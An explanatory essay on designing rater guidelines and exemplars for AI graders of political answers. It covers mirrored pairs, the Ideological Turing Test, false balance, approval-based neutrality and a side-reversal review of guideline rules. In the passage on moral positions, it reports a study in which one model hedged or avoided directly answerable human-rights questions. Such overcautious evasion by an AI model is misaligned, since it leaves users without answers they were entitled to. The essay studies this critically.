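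Pairs that reverse only the speakers also teach raters less. Raters could learn to treat both senators alike and still regard "suppress votes" as a neutral description. An unusual combination of speaker and position can also distract a rater. A Democratic senator who defends ID laws might confuse an AI grader, as the supposedly Chinese supporter of Taiwan's independence confused DeepSeek Reasoner.

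Reversing both the speaker and the claim gives the most natural counterpart, but the evidence for the two claims may differ, so the same verdict may not be right for both. This rarely causes problems for rules about loaded wording or tone, but for a rule about accuracy, the author has to check the facts on each side before giving both examples the same score.

### Where pairs go wrong

A pair can pass the count and still favour one side, because phi reflects only the side and the verdict. The examples in this table are invented.

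| Failure | One half | Other half | What a rater might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caricature | Do ID laws reduce turnout? | WHY ARE THEY LETTING FOREIGNERS VOTE??? | People on the right don't ask serious questions |
| Unequal heat | Why do they want to bring back Jim Crow? | Why are they so careless about checking ID? | Repeating the right's complaints is a lesser fault |
| Weaker argument | A case for ID laws that cites court rulings | A case against them that says ID cards are a nuisance | The left has no good arguments on this subject |
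| A counterpart nobody holds | Should we abolish the police? | Should we put a police officer in every home? | Nothing about the right, since nobody there asks this |

A weaker argument in one half of a pair is probably the hardest failure for an author to notice, because people usually know their own side's best arguments but may know only the popular version of the other side's. Both halves can be polite, grammatical and equally long, so an expert who checks them for tone will find nothing wrong.

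The last failure often comes from reversing words mechanically. Replacing "abolish" with "expand", for example, may produce a proposal that nobody makes. When a position has no fair counterpart, the author should leave the cell empty and record why, because an absurd example could make raters take the whole pair as a joke.

### The Ideological Turing Test

In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan suggested a check that suits two of these failures, the caricature and the counterpart nobody holds. His Ideological Turing Test adapts Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass as a human. A person tries to pass as someone from the other side of an argument, and people who really hold that view try to spot the imitation. If they can't, the person can describe the view convincingly.

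Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, ran a version of the test in Britain on veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. They recruited 600 people, 100 from each side of each topic, and asked each to write three reasons someone on their own side might give and three an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, on a 7-point scale, without knowing who had written them. Ten raters from each side scored every reason.

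Brand and colleagues used two pass marks. Under the absolute mark, an imitation passed if someone who actually held the view chose "agree" or "strongly agree". Under the relative mark, it passed if its rating was at least as high as the average that people on that side gave their own side's reasons, rounded to the nearest point.

| Writers | Side they imitated | Passed, relative mark | Passed, absolute mark |
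|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 71% | 32% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 54% | 54% |
| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 54% | 49% |
| Leave voters | Remain voters | 64% | 46% |
| Remain voters | Leave voters | 66% | 44% |

Vegans appear to understand their opponents far worse than their opponents understand them by the absolute mark, but the difference disappears by the relative mark, which allows for how each side rates its own reasons. Non-vegans weren't enthusiastic even about their own side's reasons, rating them 4.49 on average, while vegans rated theirs 6.00. The difference disappears partly because the relative mark sets a low bar. Since 4.49 rounds to 4, an imitation could pass if a non-vegan neither agreed nor disagreed with it. Someone who tests only the imitations, without genuine statements for comparison, could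 easily blame the guideline's writer for a side's lukewarm view of its own arguments.

The study also suggests that the second half of a pair should be written by someone who holds the view it presents, rather than by a well-read colleague. People who said that they often researched the topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were no better at imitation, and in the veganism group they were worse by the absolute mark.

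Before the rating stage, Brand and colleagues rewrote the reasons in the first person and removed sarcasm and insults, which probably raised the pass rates. For example, one reason called vaccine opponents idiots for fearing they would become magnetic, and the rewritten version simply expressed that fear in the first person. They needed these changes because they wanted to know whether people understood the arguments. In a guideline, mockery is one of the faults the check has to catch, so readers should see the draft as the author wrote it.

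Imitations were even better in an American experiment described in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. In 2019, researchers asked 902 people to write at least 100 words explaining why they were a Democrat or a Republican. Half told the truth, and half pretended to belong to the opposite party. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and guessed which were real, with a bonus for correct guesses. Readers from both parties did no better than chance, even on statements that claimed to come from their own party.

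These results are encouraging for an author who has to write both halves, but they also show that the check can miss things. Readers tended to believe what they read. A statistical model identified about 70% of the statements correctly, so the imitations differed from genuine statements in ways that people overlooked. An AI grader might respond to such differences even after human readers have approved the text. Democrats were also more likely to call Republican statements fake, whether or not they were, which is a good reason to have each side judge only its own half. The result may not hold for every subject. The write-up mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people did badly at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, the 2010 American health-care law.

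Turing's test was a conversation, and a few questions might have exposed many of these imitators. That possibility matters less for exemplars, because a rater can't question the person who supposedly wrote one.

To use the test on a guideline, the author could show each reader a drafted question beside a genuine one from the same side and ask which is the imitation. If 20 readers are only guessing, 15 or more will be right about 2% of the time, so a score that high is good evidence that the draft sounds false. A lower score is weaker evidence that the draft sounds genuine. If readers could spot the imitation 70% of the time, 15 or more would be right in only about 42% of tests, and the author would wrongly accept the draft in the rest.

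The test can't identify a weak argument, because a poor argument can still be authentic. Brand and colleagues deliberately asked for reasons an opponent might give, not the best ones. For exemplars that contain arguments, the author should also ask, for example, whether readers would choose this argument to defend their own side.

### What mirroring costs

Mirrored pairs make a guideline longer. The original two voter-ID exemplars, with their reasons, take up about 80 words, and the completed four take up about 160. At that length, four exemplars on each of five topics would come to roughly 800 words, or about 1,100 tokens, nearly twice the upper end of the length OpenAI recommends for gpt-oss-safeguard policies. The voter-ID answers are also unusually short. If each answer ran to 300 words, the 20 exemplars would take more than 6,000 words.

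Human raters can cope with some of that. For each question, NAEP scorers work through one or two practice sets of 10 to 12 papers, in addition to the anchor papers. But they concentrate on one question at a time, whereas someone rating a chatbot may switch between voter ID and a recipe. For most guidelines, one complete set of four on a contentious topic, plus a few pairs elsewhere, is probably a better use of space than full coverage.

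Raters may also learn the mirrored pairs and forget the rule. In the completed guideline, both good answers have two sentences and follow the pattern "supporters say, opponents say", while both bad answers have one sentence that begins "They want to". A rater could score all four correctly by looking only for these patterns. Mirroring stopped raters from using political side as a shortcut, but it repeated these patterns in both pairs. People who write new examples may copy them too.

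An extra pair of examples can break the pattern. For example, "Supporters say that these laws prevent fraud, but opponents have noticed that they are designed to suppress votes" seems to describe the dispute, but "have noticed" presents the accusation as fact. Its mirror is "Opponents say that these laws keep eligible people from voting, but supporters have noticed that they are fighting them to steal elections." Both deserve a low score, and a rater who relies on the pattern will score them too high. A good answer in a different form, such as one that begins by questioning the assumed motive, would also help by showing that good answers don't have to follow the pattern.

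Practice answers that have no counterpart in the guideline can show whether raters have learned the rule. New Meridian's practice sets leave out the written reasons, so raters have to work them out themselves. In *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, raters qualified by scoring at least 70% of the answers correctly in one of two sets of ten. With that pass mark, a rater given a political set with five answers from each side could qualify by getting all five right for the left and only two for the right. Requiring four out of five on each side would prevent that.

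## What if the two sides are not mirror images?

Both halves of every mirrored pair so far have had the same score. That suits a rule about loaded wording, because repeating "steal elections" and repeating "suppress votes" are the same fault. But in other cases one side's claim may be true and the other's false, or one side may want something morally worse. Some disputes also have more than two sides, and someone always has to decide which positions count as opposites.

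### False balance

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one. It often begins as an honest attempt to be fair. Reporters who want to prove they are neutral may add the other side's talking points even when those points have no factual basis, and a guideline author who worries about looking partisan could do the same.

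Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, measured the problem in coverage of global warming. They randomly sampled 636 articles from four major American newspapers, published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that covered whether people contribute to warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that they do and the view that natural fluctuations explain it all. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, an approach the Boykoffs considered closest to the science. About 6% emphasised doubts about the human contribution, and 6% presented only the human contribution.

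A mirrored pair could reproduce this fault by giving 6 points both to an answer that attributes warming to people and to an equally polished answer that attributes it to nature. The pair would pass the count of sides and verdicts, with a phi of 0, but it would give raters no reason to prefer the true answer.

*Journalistic Balancing Act?*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that opposes much climate regulation, called the Boykoffs' argument a case for censorship. That worry is stronger for a chatbot than for a newspaper, because training makes low-scoring answers rarer for every user. It is a good reason to let a high-scoring answer explain why some people doubt a finding, though it doesn't justify scoring true and false claims equally.

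The Boykoffs also treated it as bias when newspapers balanced calls for immediate, mandatory action against calls for caution. Inkstain's blog post *boykoff revisited* (2008) makes a more damaging criticism, that this confuses what science has found with what people should do about it. By 2008, Max Boykoff was drawing that distinction himself. He wrote that the human contribution to warming was a matter of clear scientific consensus, but that whether warming was a "serious threat" was a judgement call and open to legitimate debate.

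### One rule on evidence, unequal verdicts

The main reply to the problem of false balance is to apply the same standard to both sides and let the conclusions differ. For factual questions, the rule could be to state a well-supported finding plainly, whichever side it disappoints, and to treat what to do about it as an open question.

The invented examples below apply this rule to two questions. In the United States, doubts about human-caused warming are more common on the right, and fear of nuclear power is more common on the left.

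| Question | Answer | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isn't global warming just a natural cycle? | Yes. The climate has always changed on its own. | 2 | Denies a well-supported finding. |
| Isn't global warming just a natural cycle? | Some scientists blame people and others blame nature. | 3 | Presents a well-supported finding as an even dispute. |
| Isn't global warming just a natural cycle? | No. Natural cycles exist, but human emissions have caused most of the recent warming. | 6 | States the finding and explains the doubt. |
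| Isn't nuclear power the deadliest way to make electricity? | Yes. Chernobyl showed how deadly it is. | 2 | Denies a well-supported finding. |
| Isn't nuclear power the deadliest way to make electricity? | Some experts call it the deadliest source and others call it one of the safest. | 3 | Presents a well-supported finding as an even dispute. |
| Isn't nuclear power the deadliest way to make electricity? | No. Its worst accidents were serious, but coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity, mainly through air pollution. | 6 | States the finding and explains the doubt. |

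On warming, the answer that agrees with the right gets 2 points and the one that agrees with the left gets 6. On nuclear power, the scores are reversed. Within each topic, an answer's side predicts its verdict perfectly, which would be a serious fault in exemplars about loaded wording, but here the evidence explains it. Across both topics, each side has one low score and one high score, so phi is 0. The reasons also match word for word, so a rater can see that the same rule produced all six scores.

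A guideline that included only the warming question would get every verdict right and still have the original voter-ID problem, because raters could learn that the right gets facts wrong, or that answers about the climate should favour the left. The nuclear question guards against the first lesson. To guard against the second, the guideline needs a mirrored pair about policy, such as equally good speeches for and against a carbon tax, both with 6 points. The pair shows raters that the finding on warming leaves the policy question open.

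Balanced exemplars don't guarantee that both sides get the same average score. Suppose users often ask chatbots about ten disputed factual claims, and the evidence goes against the right on seven and against the left on three. If answers that agree with the evidence get 6 points and answers that contradict it get 2, answers that side with the right average (3 × 6 + 7 × 2)/10 = 3.2 and answers that side with the left average 4.8. The gap of 1.6 points comes from applying the same rule to both sides, and it would reverse if the evidence went against the left on seven claims and against the right on three. A developer who trained a chatbot to close the gap would be rewarding false answers.

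Some recent evaluations already vary the standard with the question. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, sorts prompts into types such as factual, loaded and normative (about what ought to be done) and has a separate standard of neutrality for each. In *Polistemics* (2026), Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues tested how chatbots describe party positions. Their AI judges answered only descriptive yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer takes a definite stance, and fixed rules converted the replies into passes and fails. A definite stance passes when the evidence is clear and fails when the evidence is vague, so the judge doesn't have to decide what is fair. A worked example could show these steps: "Is there a well-supported finding? Yes. Does the answer state it? No."

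Chatbots may not need much help to avoid false balance on science. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), none of three language models shifted towards false balance when users expressed scepticism. One of them, Llama, asserted the scientific consensus more often, with a measure of such language rising from 0.066 to 0.185. If other models behave similarly, the greater danger is that worked examples that give both sides equal verdicts would make them more prone to false balance.

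### When the sides disagree about the standard

The rule on evidence works only if both sides roughly agree on what counts as evidence. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a case where they don't. He asked a small Llama model whether the war in Gaza was a genocide, and kept regenerating until he had three different answers. One concluded that it was not a genocide, another that it might be, and the third listed arguments for both views.

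Two people can agree on how many civilians have died and still disagree about whether the killing is genocide. The 1948 Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. People disagree about what would prove that intent and which organisations to trust to judge it. A rater who trusts a particular human rights body may treat its report as a well-supported finding, while a rater who thinks the body is biased may treat the report as just another opinion, and both can sincerely say they are following the rule.

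A larger panel doesn't solve this. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that builds AI graders from expert judgments, handles deep disagreement between experts. The company asks a bigger group to decide and, if that fails, takes a majority vote. If six members of a ten-person panel hold one view of intent and four hold another, the six will win every time. The company also recruits panels that span different viewpoints, but an evenly divided panel might only produce a tie.

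In such cases, the author should not include a verdict on the conclusion in a worked example. The guideline can still reward an answer for stating the legal definition correctly and explaining who disagrees and why. Stray's third answer looks the most balanced, but a rater applying even this modest standard would catch its false claim that "genocide" was not a standard term in international law.

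### When the demands differ morally

Another objection is that equal treatment can be wrong even when nobody disputes the facts. The blog post *Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI* complains that researchers who define neutrality as equal representation give authoritarian views the same standing as democratic ones. Suppose a guideline pairs a speech for keeping opposition newspapers open with a speech for closing them, and gives both 6 points for clear writing. Someone who cares about a free press could reasonably say that the matching scores hide the most important difference between the speeches.

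Part of the answer is to keep the act the same when switching the political side. A speech that urges Republicans to attack Democrats at polling stations should be paired with one that urges Democrats to attack Republicans there, and a chatbot should refuse to write either. A left-wing speech about taxes would be a poor counterpart because it doesn't urge violence. Likewise, the speech about closing newspapers should be paired with one in which the other party wants to close them.

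Chatbots can also be too reluctant to take a moral position. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions that they thought a model should answer directly, without balancing viewpoints. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Both models are now old, and GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own. People who checked its classifications agreed 75% of the time. Still, the result suggests that a guideline needs at least one example in which presenting both sides gets a low score.

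In the remaining disputes, each side thinks the moral difference favours it. Many opponents of abortion think a balanced answer treats killing as an option, while many supporters of abortion rights think it treats a woman's control of her body as negotiable. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues asked Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for a balanced answer than for one that took their side. On cutting police funding, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Each balanced answer had one paragraph per side, and the researchers attribute these large drops to people disapproving of the other side being included at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

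Critics also argue that equal treatment favours whoever is already stronger. Stray and colleagues reply that equal weight helps minorities by giving a small group more influence than its numbers would. This reply works only when the weaker side is also the smaller one. Stray and colleagues add that openly favouring the weaker side would drive the other side to a different source of information, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. They accept exceptions to equal treatment, including incitement to imminent violence.

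It helps to be clear about what an exemplar's score means. If two speeches about abortion both get 6 points, they are rated as equally accurate and well argued, with no judgment about whether their positions are equally good. Stray similarly bases fairness on the equal dignity of the people who hold the views, not on the equal merit of the views. This won't satisfy someone who thinks a chatbot should never argue for one of the positions, and the guideline's author can't satisfy that person without taking a side.

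### More than two sides

A pair of examples also assumes that there are two sides, which doesn't fit a country with several parties, such as Germany. Peters and colleagues used seven German parties and eight Dutch ones, and compared how well each model treated every party. The best of the three models scored 91.8% overall for Germany, but the researchers found systematic failures that such overall scores didn't show, some of which changed with the party's name or the language of the answer. A guideline that mirrored only the two largest German parties would leave raters without an example for the other five.

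Exemplars can also be balanced across more than two parties. If each of seven parties has one good exemplar and one bad one, knowing the party doesn't help anyone guess the verdict, and party cancels out of the similarity formula just as left and right did. This takes 14 exemplars per topic, compared with four for two sides. With an AI grader, the developer can use fewer exemplars by writing one good and one bad exemplar with a gap for the party's name, then filling the gaps at random each time the grader runs. A single run may still link a party to a low score, but that link won't persist across runs.

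This only works if the same sentence makes sense for every party. Peters and colleagues also found that models softened the parties' political language. A rule that penalizes answers only for making language more heated would miss that fault, and would probably do more harm to parties that use blunt language. One exemplar could show an answer that turns a demand for immediate deportation into a wish for "stricter migration management", and another could show an answer that similarly softens a demand to seize the property of large landlords.

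Sometimes the sides don't fit on one line. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which researchers mapped statements from Danish election questionnaires along two political dimensions. Someone can be left-wing on taxes and right-wing on immigration, so an instruction to reverse the sides is ambiguous until the author says which dimension to reverse. Even in the United States, Stray and colleagues found that opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were nearly unrelated to the main liberal–conservative divide.

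The author still has to stop adding sides at some point. One method that Stray and colleagues discuss comes from the theory of fair representation. If a population of n people gets k places for viewpoints, any group of at least n/k people with sufficiently similar views should have its share of those places. With 1,000 people and four places, a like-minded group of 250 would qualify. The method depends on how many people hold a view, not on the view's quality, so it would include a popular falsehood. It is therefore better suited to choosing sides for questions about values than for questions about facts.

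### Who decides what the opposite is?

Each of these replies depends on someone deciding which positions count as opposites. The voter-ID exemplars treat supporters and opponents of the laws as opposites, which leaves out people who would require ID but issue it free to every citizen. A writer could make supporters of ID laws look more generous by choosing that position as the counterpart to "no ID", or worse by choosing "ID that costs money and takes a day to get".

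Governments make such decisions too. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a 2025 order by President Trump that requires AI models bought by the federal government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order's list of ideological biases includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, although many social scientists study both as matters of fact. The way the order classifies a subject determines which of the two requirements applies. If a rater guideline treats systemic racism as ideology, answers for and against its existence should get equal scores, but if it treats the subject as factual, raters should score answers by the evidence on each specific claim.

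Fisher and colleagues go further and argue that full neutrality is impossible. Any treatment of a political topic involves taking some position, and even the idea of neutrality favours particular values, such as tolerance. The political centre is also a position, and staying silent helps the stronger side. Nobody can fully check whether a decision was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the decision-maker's intentions are hidden. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a summary for policymakers, adds that developers make many choices about data and responses, each of which can introduce bias, and the choice of worked examples is one of these.

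Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, agrees that the middle is not neutral but concludes that neutral writing takes no position and presents each main view sympathetically, with its best arguments. His approach addresses the midpoint problem but not the choice of which views count as "main", which is also where the dispute about opposites began.

Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, and three of them bear directly on exemplars:

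| Approximation | What it asks of a chatbot | Consequence for exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform neutrality | Treat similar political questions alike | Mirrored pairs teach this directly |
| Reasonable pluralism | Present all reasonable viewpoints | Suits questions about values, but low-scoring exemplars must show where it becomes false balance |
| Output transparency | Label an answer that leans | An openly labelled lean can score higher than a hidden one |

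Mirrored pairs cover only part of what people mean by neutrality. A chatbot that gushed equally about Trump and Obama would treat them the same, but both answers would still be biased. The rule has to state that gushing is a fault, because the pair can show only that the same standard applies to both sides.

The impossibility argument correctly shows that no set of exemplars can be perfectly neutral, but it is easy to wrongly conclude from this that all sets are equally biased. For example, the completed voter-ID guideline still rests on a choice of two sides, but it no longer implies that only the right uses loaded language.

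A grader can err in the other direction by treating every difference as bias. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes a prompt for an AI grader that compares a chatbot's treatment of a left-wing and a right-wing topic. The bias score is 0 for symmetric treatment and 2 for noticeable asymmetry. The grader is told to look for differences that "reveal political bias", so a careful grader could excuse one that the evidence explains. But the scale has no separate score for that case, so it would be sensible to add a worked example of a justified difference.

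### Stray's definition: ask both sides

Stray proposes that the people who disagree, rather than the author, decide which answer is neutral. He defines the neutral answer to a controversial question as the one with maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side should say that it fairly includes their view, with the same percentage on both sides.

Stray and colleagues turned this into a formula. Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' average approval of answer y to question x, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer y* is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

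y* = the answer on the frontier that minimises |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

They tested the idea on 7,434 Americans, who rated AI answers to questions based on real Reddit posts. These are some of the average approval scores across the 20 issues:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
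| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The two sides' approval differs by 0.01 for both Grok's default answers and the balanced answers, but each side preferred the balanced ones. Equal approval alone would not distinguish the two sets of answers, so the definition of neutrality also requires high approval. The balanced answer was the most neutral on 60% of the issues.

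An author could use the same survey to choose exemplars. The author would show a draft to people on both sides, instead of deciding alone that it deserves 6 points, and revise it if one side approved of it much less than the other. The survey could also expose a weak argument in one half of a pair, because people on that side are likely to notice it.

But approval is a poor substitute for evidence. Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and avoided ones such as whether the climate is changing. They expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they have not tested this. On the warming question, the two sides might approve most equally of the even-handed answer that deserves 3 points.

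Stray's own example of an extreme case is the flat earth. He thinks it would be tiresome to hedge the earth's shape in every answer, but that an answer to someone who believes the earth is flat should include the best arguments for that view, in the hope that the better arguments for a round earth will persuade them. The rule on evidence permits this as long as the answer also says plainly that the earth is round.

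On questions about values, the author should compare approval from the two sides rather than require a fixed level of it. Stray suggests that even the best answer about genocide in Gaza might win only 20% approval from each side. A guideline that required 60% approval would then have no exemplars on that subject, and its raters would have to rely on their own politics.

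## How is the guideline text reviewed with the political sides reversed?

A guideline's rules can favour a political side, just as its worked examples can. Counting the examples won't reveal bias in the rules, but the author can find it with a valence-swap review, which reverses the political sides in each rule. If people accept a rule about one side but reject the same rule about the other, the author has to correct it or record a good reason for the difference.

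### The turnabout test

Psychologists have proposed a similar check for their own research. Duarte, Crawford and colleagues (2015), in *Political diversity will improve social psychological science*, call it a turnabout test and credit it to a 1994 paper by Philip Tetlock, one of their co-authors. Tetlock thought political psychology could never be completely neutral but that neutrality was still a useful benchmark. In a passage that the climate scientist Judith Curry reprinted in *Is the road to scientific hell paved with good moral intentions?* (2014), he argued that telling everyone to be fair-minded wasn't enough and that the field needed procedures that applied the same standards to politically popular and unpopular hypotheses.

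Duarte and colleagues worried that reviewers would not notice slants they shared. In the surveys they cite, 84% of American psychology professors called themselves liberal and 8% conservative. One of their examples is a 2010 study of people who deny "environmental realities". The researchers counted people as deniers partly because they disagreed that a major environmental catastrophe would come soon if nothing changed. Nobody had defined "major" or "soon", so the statement was not a fact that anyone could deny.

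To expose this kind of assumption, Duarte and colleagues imagine a field in which psychologists treat conservative views as facts. Its journals might publish studies of "the denial of the benefits of church attendance", or report that liberals are less ethical because they disrespect authority and private property. A liberal reader who saw nothing odd in the original study would probably object to these studies at once.

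Duarte and colleagues also list words that can indicate a hidden judgement because they imply a bad motive, such as "deny", "rationalize", "justify" and "trivialize". In a guideline, a rule to mark down answers that "rationalise inequality" implies that any defence of inequality is an excuse. This is easier to see in the reversed rule, which marks down answers that "rationalise high taxes". Such words are sometimes accurate, though. Duarte and colleagues would accept "denial" for someone who watched a time-lapse video of the sea rising over an island and said that it wasn't rising.

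Rewriting a whole text this way also has a precedent. For a 2018 study, Conway and colleagues rewrote for the left the questions that psychologists used to measure authoritarianism on the right. The original questions combined deference to authority with conservative causes, so someone who wanted strict obedience to left-wing authorities could get a low score.

### How the review works

Suppose a guideline includes the rule "Mark down an answer that calls Republican politicians fascists." The author first lists everything political in the rule: the people mentioned, the topic and any loaded terms. Here, those are Republican politicians, how to describe them, and the word "fascists."

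The author then writes the reversed version, changing only the items on the list: "Mark down an answer that calls Democratic politicians communists." Party names are easy to reverse, but a loaded term needs an equally harsh counterpart. "Socialists" would be too mild, because some Democrats call themselves that.

Next, reviewers from both sides rate the rules. Nobody should see both versions of the same rule, because someone who has just approved one may approve the other to look consistent. The author can therefore make two booklets. The first contains the original odd-numbered rules and the reversed even-numbered ones, and the second contains the other version of each rule. Half the reviewers from each side get each booklet, and nobody tells them which rules are reversed. They rate each rule from 1 to 7 on how acceptable it would be for a chatbot that people of all parties use, and explain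 any low rating.

The author can then compare the two versions of each rule:

| Original | Reversed | What the author should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Accepted | Check that the guideline covers both sides |
| Accepted | Rejected | Find out why, then correct the rule or record the reason |
| Rejected | Accepted | The same |
| Rejected | Rejected | Look for a fault that has nothing to do with political sides |

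The review isn't finished when reviewers accept both versions, because the guideline may still cover only one side. Most people would probably accept a rule against calling Republicans fascists and a rule against calling Democrats communists. But if the guideline includes only the first, a rater may allow Democrats to be called communists. The author has to add the second rule or write one that covers both.

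Equal ratings can also hide a reviewer's bias. Duarte and colleagues describe a study of mandatory school prayer by the psychologist Bob Altemeyer. People with strong right-wing authoritarian views favoured Christian prayer in American schools over Muslim prayer in Arab ones, while people whose authoritarian views were weak opposed both and so appeared consistent. When Jarret Crawford, one of Duarte's co-authors, changed "mandatory" to "voluntary", the first group still favoured Christian prayer, but the second now favoured Muslim prayer, a preference that their objection to compulsion had hidden. Similarly, a reviewer who thinks chatbots should never write campaign material will give low ratings both to a rule that allows it for Democrats and to the reversed version. The author then learns little about how that reviewer would treat the two parties on a task the reviewer found acceptable.

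When ratings differ, the author gives the difference one of three labels. A "drafting slip" is an unintended slant, which the author corrects. A "justified asymmetry" stays in the guideline, with its reason written beside it so that later reviewers can challenge it. "No counterpart" means that the other side has nothing comparable. None of these labels fits a deliberate slant, such as the reported xAI instruction to look for "woke ideology". Reversing the sides would expose that slant immediately, but whoever wrote the instruction presumably already knew about it.

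The author then repeats the review, because a correction can introduce a new problem. Suppose the rule about fascists becomes "Mark down an answer that gives a mainstream politician an extremist label." The rule names no party, but raters must decide who counts as mainstream. If they think one party has moved outside the mainstream, they'll apply the rule only to politicians from the other. A second review gives someone a chance to object to "mainstream", which the author could replace with "elected".

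### Five instructions

The first three instructions in the table come from traits that Anthropic has published, and the last two are invented. In what it calls character training, Anthropic rewards its model Claude for answers closer to a set of written traits, so the wording of a trait can affect training much as a rater guideline does. Anthropic has used traits like these since early 2024. It calls the process experimental and says it regularly revises the traits.

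| Instruction | Reversed version | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal" | The same, with "liberal" first | No difference |
| Don't take sides on "abortion rights, gun control measures, political parties, immigration policies, and social justice" | Don't take sides on the protection of unborn life, gun rights, political parties, immigration policies, and religious liberty | Drafting slip |
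| "Respect the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints" | Respect the importance of progressive values and institutions alongside more traditional viewpoints | Drafting slip or justified asymmetry |
| Mark down an answer that disputes human-caused warming | Mark down an answer that affirms human-caused warming | Justified asymmetry |
| When discussing statehood for Washington, D.C., mention that it would probably elect Democrats | Say the same about a proposed state that would probably elect Republicans | No counterpart |

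Reversing the trait "**neither conservative nor liberal**" changes only the order of two words, so it passes. But this doesn't settle how a grader decides that an answer sounds conservative or liberal. A grader might consider "illegal immigrants" conservative and "undocumented immigrants" neutral, and would then penalise only the first. The word "loaded" in the voter-ID rule raises the same problem, which the author needs mirrored examples to solve.

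The trait could also discourage true answers. If readers associate a finding with the left, an answer that states it plainly may sound liberal. Anthropic separately wants Claude to maintain factual accuracy, but a grader given only this trait might score a vaguer answer higher. Reversing the sides would not reveal this fault, because it can affect either side.

This trait lists sensitive topics and says that Claude should discuss different perspectives on them without taking a side. Two of the topics have names that one side prefers. People who want to ban abortion rarely call the issue "abortion rights", and "social justice" is mainly a term of the left. "Gun control" is less clear, since many opponents of gun control use the phrase too.

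The slip probably does little harm, because the list only tells the model when to avoid giving an opinion. But Anthropic wants Claude to use neutral terminology where possible, and a grader might take the list as an example of neutral terminology. Left-leaning reviewers who read "the protection of unborn life" in the reversed version would probably object, which would alert the author to the slip in the original. The list could instead read "abortion, guns, political parties, immigration and race", which covers many of the same topics without using either side's vocabulary.

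**Tradition and progress.** The third trait has two plausible readings. The first is even-handed, because "importance" applies to both traditional and progressive views and their order doesn't signal a preference. A reviewer who reads it this way should find the reversed version just as acceptable.

On the second reading, the trait favours conservatives. Claude should respect the importance of traditional "values and institutions", while it mentions progressive "viewpoints" alongside them. The reversed version makes this imbalance easier to notice, because a conservative who was happy with the original might ask why progressives now have "values and institutions" and tradition has only "viewpoints".

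Anthropic may have wanted to correct a lean to the left, although it doesn't give that reason. If that was the intent, the wording could be a justified asymmetry, and the recorded reason should include a measurement of the lean. The author would need to repeat the measurement for each new model, since a correction that outlasts the lean becomes a bias. If nobody intended a correction, the difference is a drafting slip, which the author can remove by asking for respect for "both traditional and progressive values and institutions".

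**Human-caused warming.** Reviewers should reject the reversed version because it penalises a well-supported finding. The author records that reason and keeps the original rule, but should check that the rule covers only answers that dispute the finding. "Disputes human-caused warming" is reasonably precise, but "Denies the climate crisis" is too broad because it could also cover an answer that only opposes a carbon tax.

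Duarte and colleagues apply a similar test to the 2010 questionnaire. One of its categories was denial of the need to live within the constraints of nature. They point out that this is a view about how people should live, so no data could show it to be true. An author who labels a rule a justified asymmetry because of the evidence should be able to name an observation that would prove the rule wrong.

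**Statehood for Washington, D.C.** The party likely to gain is relevant here, and reviewers would probably accept the instruction, but a counterpart is hard to find. Someone from rural northern California might suggest the proposed state of Jefferson, which would probably elect Republicans. However, the House of Representatives has twice passed a bill to make Washington a state, and Jefferson has never come close to that. The label can stay, but the suggestion shows why an author should ask people from the other side before applying it.

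An instruction without a counterpart can still lead raters to look for self-interest on only one side. The author could replace it with a broader instruction to mention which party would probably gain from a proposed change to voting or representation. That instruction also covers voter-ID laws, so raters would apply it to proposals from both parties.

### Who should write the reversals?

The guideline's author is often a poor choice to write the reversals alone, because finding a phrase of equal force requires a good knowledge of the other side's vocabulary. In the British test by Brand and colleagues, people imitated their opponents' reasons fairly well, but many attempts failed. *Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility* (Petrova, 2026) reports on the same study, and its main finding suggests that someone who is less hostile to the other side may write better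 reversals than someone who has only read a lot about it.

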